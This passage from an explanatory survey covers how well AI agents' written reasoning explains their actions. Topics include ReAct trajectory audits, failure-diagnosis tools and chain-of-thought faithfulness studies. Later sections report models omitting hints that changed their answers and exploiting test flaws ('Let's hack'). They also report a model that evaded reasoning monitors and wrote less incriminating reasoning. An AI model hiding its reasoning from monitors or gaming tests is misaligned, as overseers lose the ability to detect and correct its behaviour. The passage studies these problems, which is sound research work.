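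A person can correct the agent by editing a thought, because the edited thought stays in the context and can change every later step. Yao and colleagues argue that act-only agents are harder to correct, because replacing a few actions may not change the rest of the agent's behaviour.

### What 200 trajectories contained

To compare ReAct with chain-of-thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues randomly picked 50 trajectories with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones from each method. They read all 200 and labelled how each had succeeded or failed.

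| Outcome | What the readers found | ReAct (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Sound reasoning and facts | 94 | 86 |
| Correct answer | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6 | 14 |
| Incorrect answer | Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47 | 16 |
| Incorrect answer | Search returned nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Incorrect answer | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0 | 56 |
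| Incorrect answer | Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 29 | 28 |

Hallucination accounted for more than half of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's, a gap too large to be chance. ReAct failed more often through poor reasoning or unhelpful searches. In one frequent pattern specific to ReAct, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

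The difference among correct answers is much weaker evidence, since three trajectories against seven could easily be chance. These cases do show why someone might read a successful run, because all ten would have passed a check of the final answer.

People reading the trajectories also found mistakes in the test. One question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the reference answer was written. ReAct found the current figure, but its answer was marked wrong. Readers could see from the observation that the reference answer was out of date.

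The audit doesn't show that thoughts make errors easier to find. Chain-of-thought reasoning is just as visible as ReAct's, so the drop in hallucination must come mainly from searching. Yao and colleagues did not include act-only trajectories, time the readers or report how often two readers agreed on a label. They also labelled the trajectories themselves, and could tell from a trajectory's format which method produced it.

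An unsupported statement in a thought could count as either a hallucination or a reasoning error, so the 0% for hallucination depends partly on how the readers separated the two. The ReAct failure rates of 47%, 23% and 29% also don't quite fit the described sample of 50 trajectories, because shares of 50 can only be even percentages.

### Diagnosing a short failed run

Suppose an agent with the same Wikipedia tools has to answer the question "Who was mayor of Ostrey when the Tarn Library opened?" The places are again invented.

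| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the year the Tarn Library opened, then the mayor of Ostrey in that year. | search[Tarn Library] | The Tarn Library is a public library in Ostrey. Building work began in 1952. The library opened in 1955. It has two reading rooms. It lends 40,000 books. |
| 2 | The library opened in 1952, so I need the mayor of Ostrey in 1952. | search[Mayor of Ostrey] | Could not find Mayor of Ostrey. Similar: ['List of mayors of Ostrey', 'Ostrey', 'Ostrey Town Hall']. |
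| 3 | The list of mayors should name the mayor in 1952, so I should open it. | search[Ostrey] | Ostrey is a market town. It lies on the River Velm. It has a weekly market. Its town hall dates from 1880. A railway reached it in 1874. |
| 4 | This page does not name the mayor. I should search Ostrey. | search[Ostrey] | The same five sentences |
| 5–7 | The same thought | search[Ostrey] | The same five sentences |

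After the seventh step the controller submits an empty answer. The run contains four different problems:

- **A bad inference from a good observation.** The article gives 1955 as the opening year, but the thought in step 2 says 1952.
- **A bad observation.** The search in step 2 was reasonable, but it returned no article.
- **A wrong action after a sound thought.** In step 3 the agent decides to open the list of mayors and then opens the page about the town.
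- **A repeating loop.** From step 4 onwards the agent issues a search that has already failed to help, without changing anything.

All four roughly match items in a checklist for automated diagnosis from *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Its labels include misread tool output, empty results from the environment, a mismatch between plan and action, and retries with no change of strategy.

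Thoughts help with two of the four problems here. The failed search and the loop would be just as obvious in an act-only log. The wrong date would not appear there, because the agent never got far enough to use it. The log would show the search for Ostrey in step 3, but a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen the wrong page or had meant to open a different one.

Finding an error is also easier than deciding which error caused the failure. The agent gave no answer because it got stuck after step 3. If someone corrected only that action, the agent would probably find who was mayor in 1952 and give the wrong name. Correcting only the date would still leave the agent stuck, so this run needs both corrections.

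### Correcting a run by editing its thoughts

Yao and colleagues tried such a correction on one ALFWorld game. The agent had failed because of a hallucinated sentence in its thought at act 17. A person deleted that sentence, added some hints to the thought at act 23, and let the agent choose its own actions from there. The agent then completed the task.

Yao and colleagues used greedy decoding in ALFWorld, so a rerun without the edits would probably have failed in the same way. The edits therefore seem to be why the agent succeeded. But the person's hints also helped, so the result does not show that removing the false sentence would have been enough. Yao and colleagues present the case as an example and leave a systematic study to later work. They suggest that such edits could save effort, since a person would change a couple of thoughts instead of typing tens of actions.

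*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind. Annotators had marked the step that caused each of 102 failures by coding agents. In 30 randomly chosen runs, the researchers replaced the marked step with a corrected one, such as a better diagnosis, plan or code edit, without looking at the reference solution. They kept everything before that step and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded.

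This is much stronger evidence that fixing one step can make a failed run succeed. Some of the replacements changed code instead of reasoning, so it isn't purely a test of thought editing. Wang and colleagues also report no runs that resumed from the same point without a correction, so some of the corrected runs might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The people making the corrections had already studied the failures, whereas a developer with a new failure must first find the step that went wrong.

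### Finding the decisive step in a long run

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory. A crashing program usually reports an error at the point of failure, but an agent may misunderstand its instructions in the first step, continue without any error message and deliver the wrong result dozens of steps later.

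Long trajectories are hard to read. The 102 coding runs in *TrajAudit* average 51.7 steps and about 5,600 characters per step, so an average run is roughly as long as a short novel. Observations, such as directory listings and code files, make up about three quarters of the text.

Long runs also contain many mistakes that don't matter. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed trajectories. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, but only one in each run was labelled as the cause of failure. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% stayed uncorrected but had no effect. The annotators agreed only moderately on which steps contained errors, and less on what happened to those errors later.

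#### What counts as decisive

Both teams use a definition from Who&When, an earlier set of failed runs. Let τ be a failed trajectory with steps η₁, …, η_T, and let Z equal 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Step t is decisive if some replacement for ηₜ, with all earlier steps unchanged, would lead to a run τ̄ₜ with Z(τ̄ₜ) = 0. The target is the earliest such step:

t* = min { t : some replacement for ηₜ gives Z(τ̄ₜ) = 0 }

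Applied alone, the formula could pick a step that contains no mistake, because replacing an ordinary first step with a brilliant plan might make a failed run succeed. The annotators therefore follow further rules. Qi and colleagues require an explicit mistake, supported by evidence in the record. Wang and colleagues count an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so trying out a wrong hypothesis doesn't count as one.

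Even with such rules, people often disagree. Qi and colleagues gave three annotators 110 failed coding runs, details of the failing tests and suggestions from three language models. In 24 of the runs, no two annotators chose the same step. The researchers dropped those runs and kept the other 86, so the accuracy figures below leave out some of the hardest cases.

#### A debugger for people

In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested whether a better display helps people diagnose coding agents. Their debugger shows the controller's exchanges with the model and with the tools as two parallel conversations. A language model summarises each message in a sentence, and a side panel shows how the code changed after each tool call.

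A developer can also pause a run before or after any model or tool call and edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or its result. This restores some of the control that Yao and colleagues had over plain text, though developers would not be able to edit Anthropic's signed thinking blocks this way. Connecting the debugger to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code in each.

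Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in the study. Half used AgentStepper, and half read the raw logs in a code editor. They first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which a coding agent got stuck repeating the same edit. Then, for each of two failed runs, they had 12 minutes to find the bug that caused the failure.

| Task | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
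|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The debugger barely improved how well people understood what the agent did, but it seems to have helped them find bugs. Hutter and Pradel excluded one AgentStepper user's answers to the bug tasks because that person already had experience with the agents. That left five people with the debugger and six without it. On each bug, three of the five succeeded, compared with one of the six. Hutter and Pradel call both differences statistically significant, but if the debugger had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about one time in five.

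Both groups could see the agents' reasoning, so the study compares two displays of the same record and does not test whether seeing the reasoning helps. Also, the bugs were in the controller, not in the model's reasoning. In one run, the tool falsely reported that it had applied a code change. The agent's thoughts could not reveal the error because the agent had received that report, but the panel of code changes showed the discrepancy.

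#### TrajAudit

*TrajAudit* hands the diagnosis to another language model. The 102 runs come from four coding agents working on real software projects, and each ended with exactly one failing test. The tool works in three stages:

1. A model reads the failing test and its error message and guesses which phase of the work went wrong.
2. A program hides every observation that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception".
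3. An investigating agent reads the shortened trajectory with the guess from the first stage, reopens hidden observations where it needs them, and names the decisive step.

The second stage hid the observations of 94.6% of the steps, and the investigating agent reopened only a fifth of those. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model and no reference solution, TrajAudit identified the exact step in 52.0% of the runs. The best two rival methods reached 30.4%. Counting answers up to three steps away raises TrajAudit's score to 65.7%.

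The first stage mattered most, and exact accuracy fell to 34.3% without it. Much of the tool's success therefore depends on evidence about the failure from outside the agent's run. Someone debugging an agent in use may have no failing test to start from.

TrajAudit was least accurate on early errors. It located only 19–26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, depending on the model used for diagnosis, compared with 54–57% near the middle. When it was wrong, it picked a step after the actual error 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that an error in the middle interrupts a series of sound steps, whereas an agent that starts with a flawed plan may follow it consistently throughout. People can read the plan, but they may not see that it is wrong until the code based on it fails.

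#### TRAJDEBUG

*TRAJDEBUG* covers a wider range of tasks, with 869 failed runs from seven sets. The tool receives each run and the fact that it failed, but no failing tests or correct answers. It first summarises each step at three levels of detail. It then looks for errors and must support each one with two exact quotations: the agent's mistaken words and the instruction, result or earlier statement that they contradict.

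Next, the method groups errors that violate the same requirement and determines what happened to them later in the run. It keeps a group if the error still affected the end of the run or took more than half of the run to repair. A language model then chooses the decisive step from the remaining candidates.

In one example, a customer asked an airline agent to change a booking and consider an upgrade to business class for no more than $200. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152, although the airline's rules required the same cabin for every flight in a booking. The system then charged for both flights, the payment failed, and the agent tried one payment method after another before transferring the customer to a human. TRAJDEBUG found nine groups of errors and kept four. It chose step 25, as the human annotators had. It did not choose an earlier mistake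 about a $30 insurance fee, because correcting it would have left the impossible upgrade in place.

The table compares TRAJDEBUG with a single prompt that asks the same model, Qwen3-235B, to name the decisive step.

| Failed runs from | Average number of steps | Single prompt, exact step (%) | TRAJDEBUG, exact step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 8.7 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 28.7 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
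| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 29.3 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Who&When, handcrafted | 51.6 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| WebShop | 51.8 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| ALFWorld | 60.0 | 9.0 | 26.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 119.7 | 17.4 | 24.4 |
| Average of the seven sets | 50.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |

TRAJDEBUG beats the single prompt on every set, but it finds only about a quarter of the decisive steps in runs of 50 steps or more. It also uses about 40 times as many tokens as the single prompt. When Qi and colleagues ran the single prompt 40 times, using a similar number of tokens, and took the most common answer, accuracy reached 29.6%.

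The single-prompt results may understate what a model can do with a whole run, because Qi and colleagues cut each step to 2,048 characters and limited the trajectory to 16,384 tokens, which is very little for 120 steps of coding. But allowing longer steps did not improve accuracy.

Several other figures around 40% in the paper measure different things. When an answer up to three steps too early also counted as correct, models given a single prompt scored between 40.1% and 44.3%, and TRAJDEBUG scored 50.2%. TRAJDEBUG's exact accuracy is 41.8% if every run counts equally, a figure raised by τ²-Bench, where it does best and which supplies almost half of the runs. For a person who only needs to know roughly where to look, the most useful figure may be 72.8%, the average share of cases in which TRAJDEBUG came within five steps of the right step.

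The gap between TrajAudit's 52.0% and TRAJDEBUG's 24.4% on coding tasks doesn't show that TrajAudit is the better tool. TrajAudit had the failing test to work from, and its runs were shorter than the coding runs in TRAJDEBUG.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis helps an agent on its next attempt. They turned TRAJDEBUG's findings into advice and let GLM-5.1, a language model, retry the tasks it had failed. Its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice based on a simple prompt did almost as well, differing by only one or two tasks in each of the three sets. The researchers report no retries without advice, so part of the improvement may come from having a second chance.

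To avoid that problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they collected advice from failures on a third of the tasks and gave it to the agent for the other two thirds. TRAJDEBUG's advice raised success by 5.7 points on average. Advice from the simple prompt helped on one set, made no difference on another and lowered the score on the third.

### How much do the thoughts contribute?

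None of these three studies tests whether diagnosis gets worse without the thoughts, but some of their results are relevant. TrajAudit's second stage hides observations but keeps the thoughts and actions. Accuracy was 52.0% with that stage and 38.2% when every observation was shown. Thoughts and actions with a few selected observations were therefore a better basis for diagnosis than the complete record. The experiment didn't test thoughts and actions separately, so it doesn't show how much the thoughts alone help.

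Another result from the same comparison suggests that finding errors does not always require the reasoning. FAMAS ignores the reasoning, reduces each run to a standard list of behaviours, and looks for those typical of failed runs. It scored 30.4%, the same as TRAIL, which reads the full trajectory including the thoughts. However, FAMAS had at least three runs of each task to compare, while TRAIL had one.

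Qi and colleagues' annotators also recorded where each decisive error appeared. In customer service, 60.7% appeared in the agent's reasoning and only 6.1% in the action itself. In coding, the figures were 57.1% and 13.0%. This supports the idea that a record of reasoning can expose a mistake before its effects appear. However, the reasoning isn't always a private thought. In the airline example, the agent made its decisive error in a message to the customer, which an act-only log would also have kept.

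To diagnose other failures, people need records besides the agent's thoughts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and warn that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. They treat reasoning as one of five kinds of information a log may contain, alongside the agent's state, the inputs and results of its operations, measurements such as time and cost, and its permissions. For example, an agent might write that it is allowed to delete a file, but an investigator would need the permission record to check.

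## Do the written thoughts show why the agent acted?

The written thoughts only partly show why the agent acted. Changing a model's written reasoning can change what it does next, so the text often has some influence. But models also leave out hints that changed their answers, and some actions contradict the thought just before them. One team found such contradictions in 1.4% to 3.7% of the steps of three coding agents. Another found that even the largest phone-operating agents it tested wrote the right thought and then took the wrong action in more than 10% of steps.

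### What the record can confirm

The controller's log shows what the agent did and what came back, but for a thought it confirms only that the model wrote it. Anyone who wants to use the thought as an explanation has three things to check:

- Influence: would the agent have acted differently with another thought, or with none?
- Completeness: does the thought leave out anything else that affected the action?
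- Truth: do the statements in the thought agree with the observations and with the world?

A thought is faithful if it influenced the action and gives the full reason for it, so a false thought can still be faithful. In the Tarn Library run, the agent misread a year. If it had gone on to name the mayor for the wrong year, the false thought would have explained the wrong answer well. In the Velm Bridge run, the agent gave "a bridge designer is a person" as its reason for searching for Ada Korsten. That is true, but Ada Korsten was also the first title on the list. If the model tends to pick the first title, the thought leaves out part of the reason.

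*Beyond Correctness* (2025) defines three checks for search agents: whether the search fits the thought before it, whether the next thought uses the result, and whether the collected evidence supports the answer. The misread date fails the second check. All three checks compare parts of the trajectory with each other, so they can reveal a contradiction but not an influence the agent never wrote down.

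### Changing the reasoning

Researchers test whether written reasoning influences an answer by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, cut each sample off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer is the same wherever the reasoning is cut, it was probably determined before the model wrote the reasoning.

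In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. Changing 24% to 20% in its reasoning clearly influenced the answer, because the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

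The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns measure how much the answers changed after a cut or a mistake. A score of 0 means they never changed, and higher scores mean they changed more often.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Effect of a cut | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
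| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other science datasets. On LogiQA, it had the second-largest effect on the answers but raised accuracy by only about one point. An agent's thoughts may likewise affect its actions without improving its score.

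Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not raise accuracy, and paraphrased it, which made little difference. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to have come from its content rather than from extra computing time or particular wording. These are old models, and the researchers had no independent way to observe the process inside them. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer version of the test that corrupts single steps and also analyses the model's internal states.

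Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to an agent in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the researchers could find the point at which the model committed to a move in the text, its preference had settled before that point, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

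Much of the later text therefore came after the choice and did not change it. The sentence announcing the move was almost never the point at which the agent decided. The reasoning still mattered, because when the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the forced move followed the transplanted text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) similarly reports that swapping the reasoning changed which file an agent moved.

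### Planting a hint

A thought can influence an action and still omit other influences on it. To test for such omissions, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to a supposed expert. The models moved towards the suggested answer and justified it in their reasoning without mentioning the expert.

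In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention what changed their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

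Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The training method and model family predicted this share better than the number of parameters did. So the low figures from two models in 2025 don't describe reasoning models in general.

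The percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. For hints that suggested an answer the user favoured, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

Planted hints are artificial, but omissions also occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models rationalised biased answers or took illogical shortcuts on ordinary questions. Models trained to reason did better than others but still made these errors. Researchers have also started using the hint test on agents with tools. In *RadAgent* (2026), a language model checks whether an agent that interprets chest scans explicitly acknowledges using a planted hint.

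Researchers could use the same method on the Velm Bridge agent by rerunning the third search with the titles in different orders. If the agent always opened whichever title came first and never mentioned the order, its written thoughts would omit a real influence on its choice.

### When the action contradicts the thought

When an agent writes that it will do one thing and then does another, neither test is needed. Such a mismatch differs from the invalid actions in the ALFWorld experiments, where an agent could follow its thought but word the command wrongly.

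Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, manually checked 120 trajectories from three coding agents. The table gives the share of steps in which the action did not match the thought.

| Agent | All runs (%) | Successful runs (%) | Failed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| OpenHands | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

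A single mismatch between thought and action can seriously set back a run. In one case, RepairAgent, which ran on the old GPT-3.5 model, found a plausible fix for a bug and set out to refine it, but then submitted an empty fix. The run continued to step 38, even though a correct patch was available at step 6. Mismatches appeared in 12 of 30 failed RepairAgent runs and 1 of 10 successful ones, but the failed runs were also nearly twice as long, so there were more chances for a mismatch to occur.

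Bouzenia and Pradel also compared each thought with the result before it, which tests whether the thought is true. RepairAgent and OpenHands each misread the result in just over 3% of cases. The result had no effect on the next thought in another 3.4% of cases for RepairAgent and 6.8% for OpenHands. Both agents misread or ignored results more often than they acted against their thoughts.

Mismatches seem more common in agents that operate phones, where an action may be a tap at an exact point on the screen. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another*, compared each step with a reference action. Let a be the agent's action, a* the reference action, and f(c) the action that the thought c implies. They defined two kinds of gap:

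- Execution gap: f(c) = a* but a ≠ a*, so the thought is right and the action is wrong.
- Reasoning gap: f(c) ≠ a* but a = a*, so the action is right and the thought is wrong.

The thought and the action disagree in both cases. They can also disagree when both are wrong, so the two gaps together give a minimum:

P(f(c) ≠ a) ≥ execution gap + reasoning gap

Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. They shrank as models grew but stayed above 10% for agents with 72 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues warn that someone who trusts a plausible thought may unknowingly approve a harmful action.

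Reasoning gaps make it harder to learn why a run succeeded. Dong and colleagues attribute some of these gaps to shortcuts from training, in which the agent had learned which action fits a screen and took it despite what it had just written.

These figures depend on another model, which inferred what action each thought implied. It also saw the screenshot and any earlier steps, because phrases such as "the button below" make no sense without them. When a thought was vague, the model could have worked out the right action from that context, making the execution gap look larger than it was. Dong and colleagues checked the model against human labels on a sample and found it accurate, but they left out cases where the two annotators disagreed or could not decide.

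In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to compare the stated plan with the action at each step, and counted only the steps where the rules could make that comparison. A trained agent based on Qwen3.5-9B followed its plan in 83.7% of those steps. In one mismatch, it wrote that it would tap a "+" button but issued a command to launch an app.

The ordinary training in this study penalises the whole response when an action is wrong, including a correct plan. Cai and colleagues tried several changes:

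| Training | Tasks solved, out of 116 | Actions that followed the plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 83.7 |
| Also corrects wrong actions | 71 | 80.0 |
| Corrects wrong actions only after a right plan | 73 | 86.4 |
| Also protects the right plan from the penalty | 80 | 89.7 |

Correcting the agent's actions without regard to its plan made its thoughts a worse guide to what it did, even though the agent solved one more task. More agreement between thoughts and actions isn't always better. Cai and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve it by changing its plan to fit a wrong action.

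*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models correctly judge that they need a tool with whether they then call one. On tasks that always required a tool, Qwen3-235B without thinking more often judged that it needed a tool but didn't call one than called one after judging that it didn't need it. The difference was 42.58 percentage points, compared with 1.96 points for the thinking version. Reasoning seems to help models act on their correct judgments, although the difference could also be small because the two kinds of mismatch were about equally common.

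### The case for reading incomplete reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's reasoning can be worth reading even when it is incomplete. They propose that an automated monitor read the reasoning and flag signs of harmful intent, so that a developer can block or review the action. Such a monitor is useful as long as the reasoning reveals some misbehaviour that the actions alone would not.

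Korbak and colleagues' main argument is that most language models must use written text as working memory for any sufficiently long chain of reasoning. They call this the necessity to think out loud. To produce each token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers in one direction. It can return an intermediate result to the early layers only by writing it as a token and reading it back.

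Models may also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is a weaker basis for monitoring because training could remove it. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how many of these cases came from need and how many from this tendency.

Even on hard tasks, where some necessary reasoning will appear in the text, other reasoning may be missing, and training could push the text away from language people understand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes measuring legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning behind the answer the text contains.

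### Short thoughts before easy actions

Many ReAct thoughts aren't necessary for the action that follows. In the Velm Bridge run, the first search uses a name from the question, and the third uses a name from the latest observation. A capable model can copy a name into a search without writing a thought first. Removing every thought barely lowered the HotpotQA score in 2022, so the model seldom needed them to reach the right answer.

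Lanham's results suggest the same for easy questions, where cutting the reasoning rarely changed the answer. The models also relied less on their written reasoning for easier sums, and on most tasks the largest model relied on it less than a 13-billion-parameter model did. As models do more without writing out their reasoning, more of an agent's steps will probably count as easy.

An unnecessary thought can still influence the action once it is in the context, as the false thoughts that Kim and colleagues inserted did. A short thought may therefore influence an action that the model would have taken without it. A harmless-looking thought is also poor evidence that nothing else influenced the action.

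Thoughts that carry information between steps are probably better evidence of why the agent acted. In ALFWorld, a list of places to search can guide several later commands, and a thought can combine facts from separate results. If the controller allows it, a developer can test a thought by deleting it and sampling the next action several times. If the action stays the same, the model didn't need the thought for that step.

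How well a thought explains an action also depends on how the model learned to write thoughts. Korbak and colleagues trust prompted reasoning from ordinary models less than the reasoning of models trained to think before answering, because prompted reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. PaLM was imitating handwritten thoughts, so its thoughts could resemble an annotator's explanation without reflecting how it chose the action.

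### Summaries and less revealing reasoning in 2026

Several developers now show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. A summary can drop a detail that would have explained an action, and users can't compare it with the original. They also can't test whether the reasoning influenced the action by editing the summary, since the agent acted on the original reasoning.

A reader who sees only the final answer misses even more. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning traces, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. Young did not test summaries, whose rate could fall anywhere between the two.

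Korbak and colleagues note that publishing the raw reasoning could let users spot and report errors, but might also put pressure on developers to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less informative. They make no recommendation either way.

Developers can still monitor reasoning that users don't see, but it may now reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. Astra's technical report calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

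Astra evaded monitoring in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI says its findings come largely from such tests and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. But the technical report, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also describes a decline on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include tests without that pressure.

These evaluations measure whether the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, so they don't show how well Astra's thoughts explain an ordinary search or code edit. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and infers that evasion may be a risk mainly in tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument from necessity, because a model can do those tasks without writing much down.

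Changes in model design could weaken that argument for harder tasks too. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more reasoning before writing a token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

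## Does visible reasoning help people judge when to trust an answer?

Visible reasoning makes people more willing to accept a model's answers, but it does not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a 2026 experiment with exam questions, people who saw the model's reasoning accepted more of its correct answers and about as many of its wrong ones. In a 2025 experiment on hiring, people followed the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even though they had important information that the AI lacked. Participants in both experiments saw reasoning next to an answer, without actions or observations. The few studies of people supervising agents suggest that supervisors miss errors in long records.

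### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system whose results are uncertain, while reliance is a choice, such as submitting the system's answer or letting an agent make a payment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from human-factors research and adds that appropriate reliance also depends on the task and on how accurate the advice is.

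Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs". Many experiments measure agreement instead, which is how often a person's final decision matches the AI's. Agreement can overstate reliance, because the person may have reached the same decision without the AI.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so it takes two numbers to describe. Let a₁ be the share of correct answers that a person accepts, and a₀ the share of wrong answers that they accept. A perfect judge has a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0. If a share q of the AI's answers is correct, the share of the person's judgments that are right is

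q·a₁ + (1 − q)(1 − a₀)

Someone who accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the AI. If a new display raises the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers by the same amount, people accept more answers but are no better at telling which ones are correct.

People can also report less trust in a system without relying on it less, so a questionnaire about trust is not enough to show whether an interface makes them more careful. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets the claims in an AI's answer about research papers against the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the open design may itself have seemed trustworthy, and that several participants edited little because they were short of time.

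### What ReAct's claim of trustworthiness rests on

Yao and colleagues call ReAct more "trustworthy" than chain-of-thought and credit its access to an outside source of knowledge. Their evidence is the audit of 200 trajectories, in which ReAct hallucinated less. This supports the claim that ReAct's reasoning deserves more trust on average, but it doesn't show whether users trust ReAct more or whether they reject its wrong answers. The main text and the appendices with additional results and experimental details contain no study of users' trust. The closest thing to one is the ALFWorld game in which a person edited two of the agent's thoughts.

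On HotpotQA, roughly half of ReAct's answers were wrong, even when correct answers worded differently from the reference answer were counted as right. Users therefore needed a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### When the reader knows something the AI does not

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. Each judged 40 candidates from résumés that rated education, experience and personality fit from 1 to 5. The study defined good hires with a statistical formula that gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. Participants worked out the pattern from ten past decisions.

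For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, as the AI did. For the other 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI still lacked it. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people on the first 20 candidates and less accurate on the other 20. A good judge would therefore follow the AI often at first and override it more later.

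Participants made their own decision about each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned $0.075 for each correct decision and received no feedback between rounds. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three displays:

- No reasoning: a spinner with the words "AI is thinking".
- Brief reasoning: one line of argument that led to the recommendation.
- Extensive reasoning: three lines of argument that all led to the same recommendation.

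The text came from a streamlined version of the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was more like the summaries that commercial products show than a raw trace.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without personality fit (%) | Agreement with personality fit (%) | Accuracy gained from personality fit (points) |
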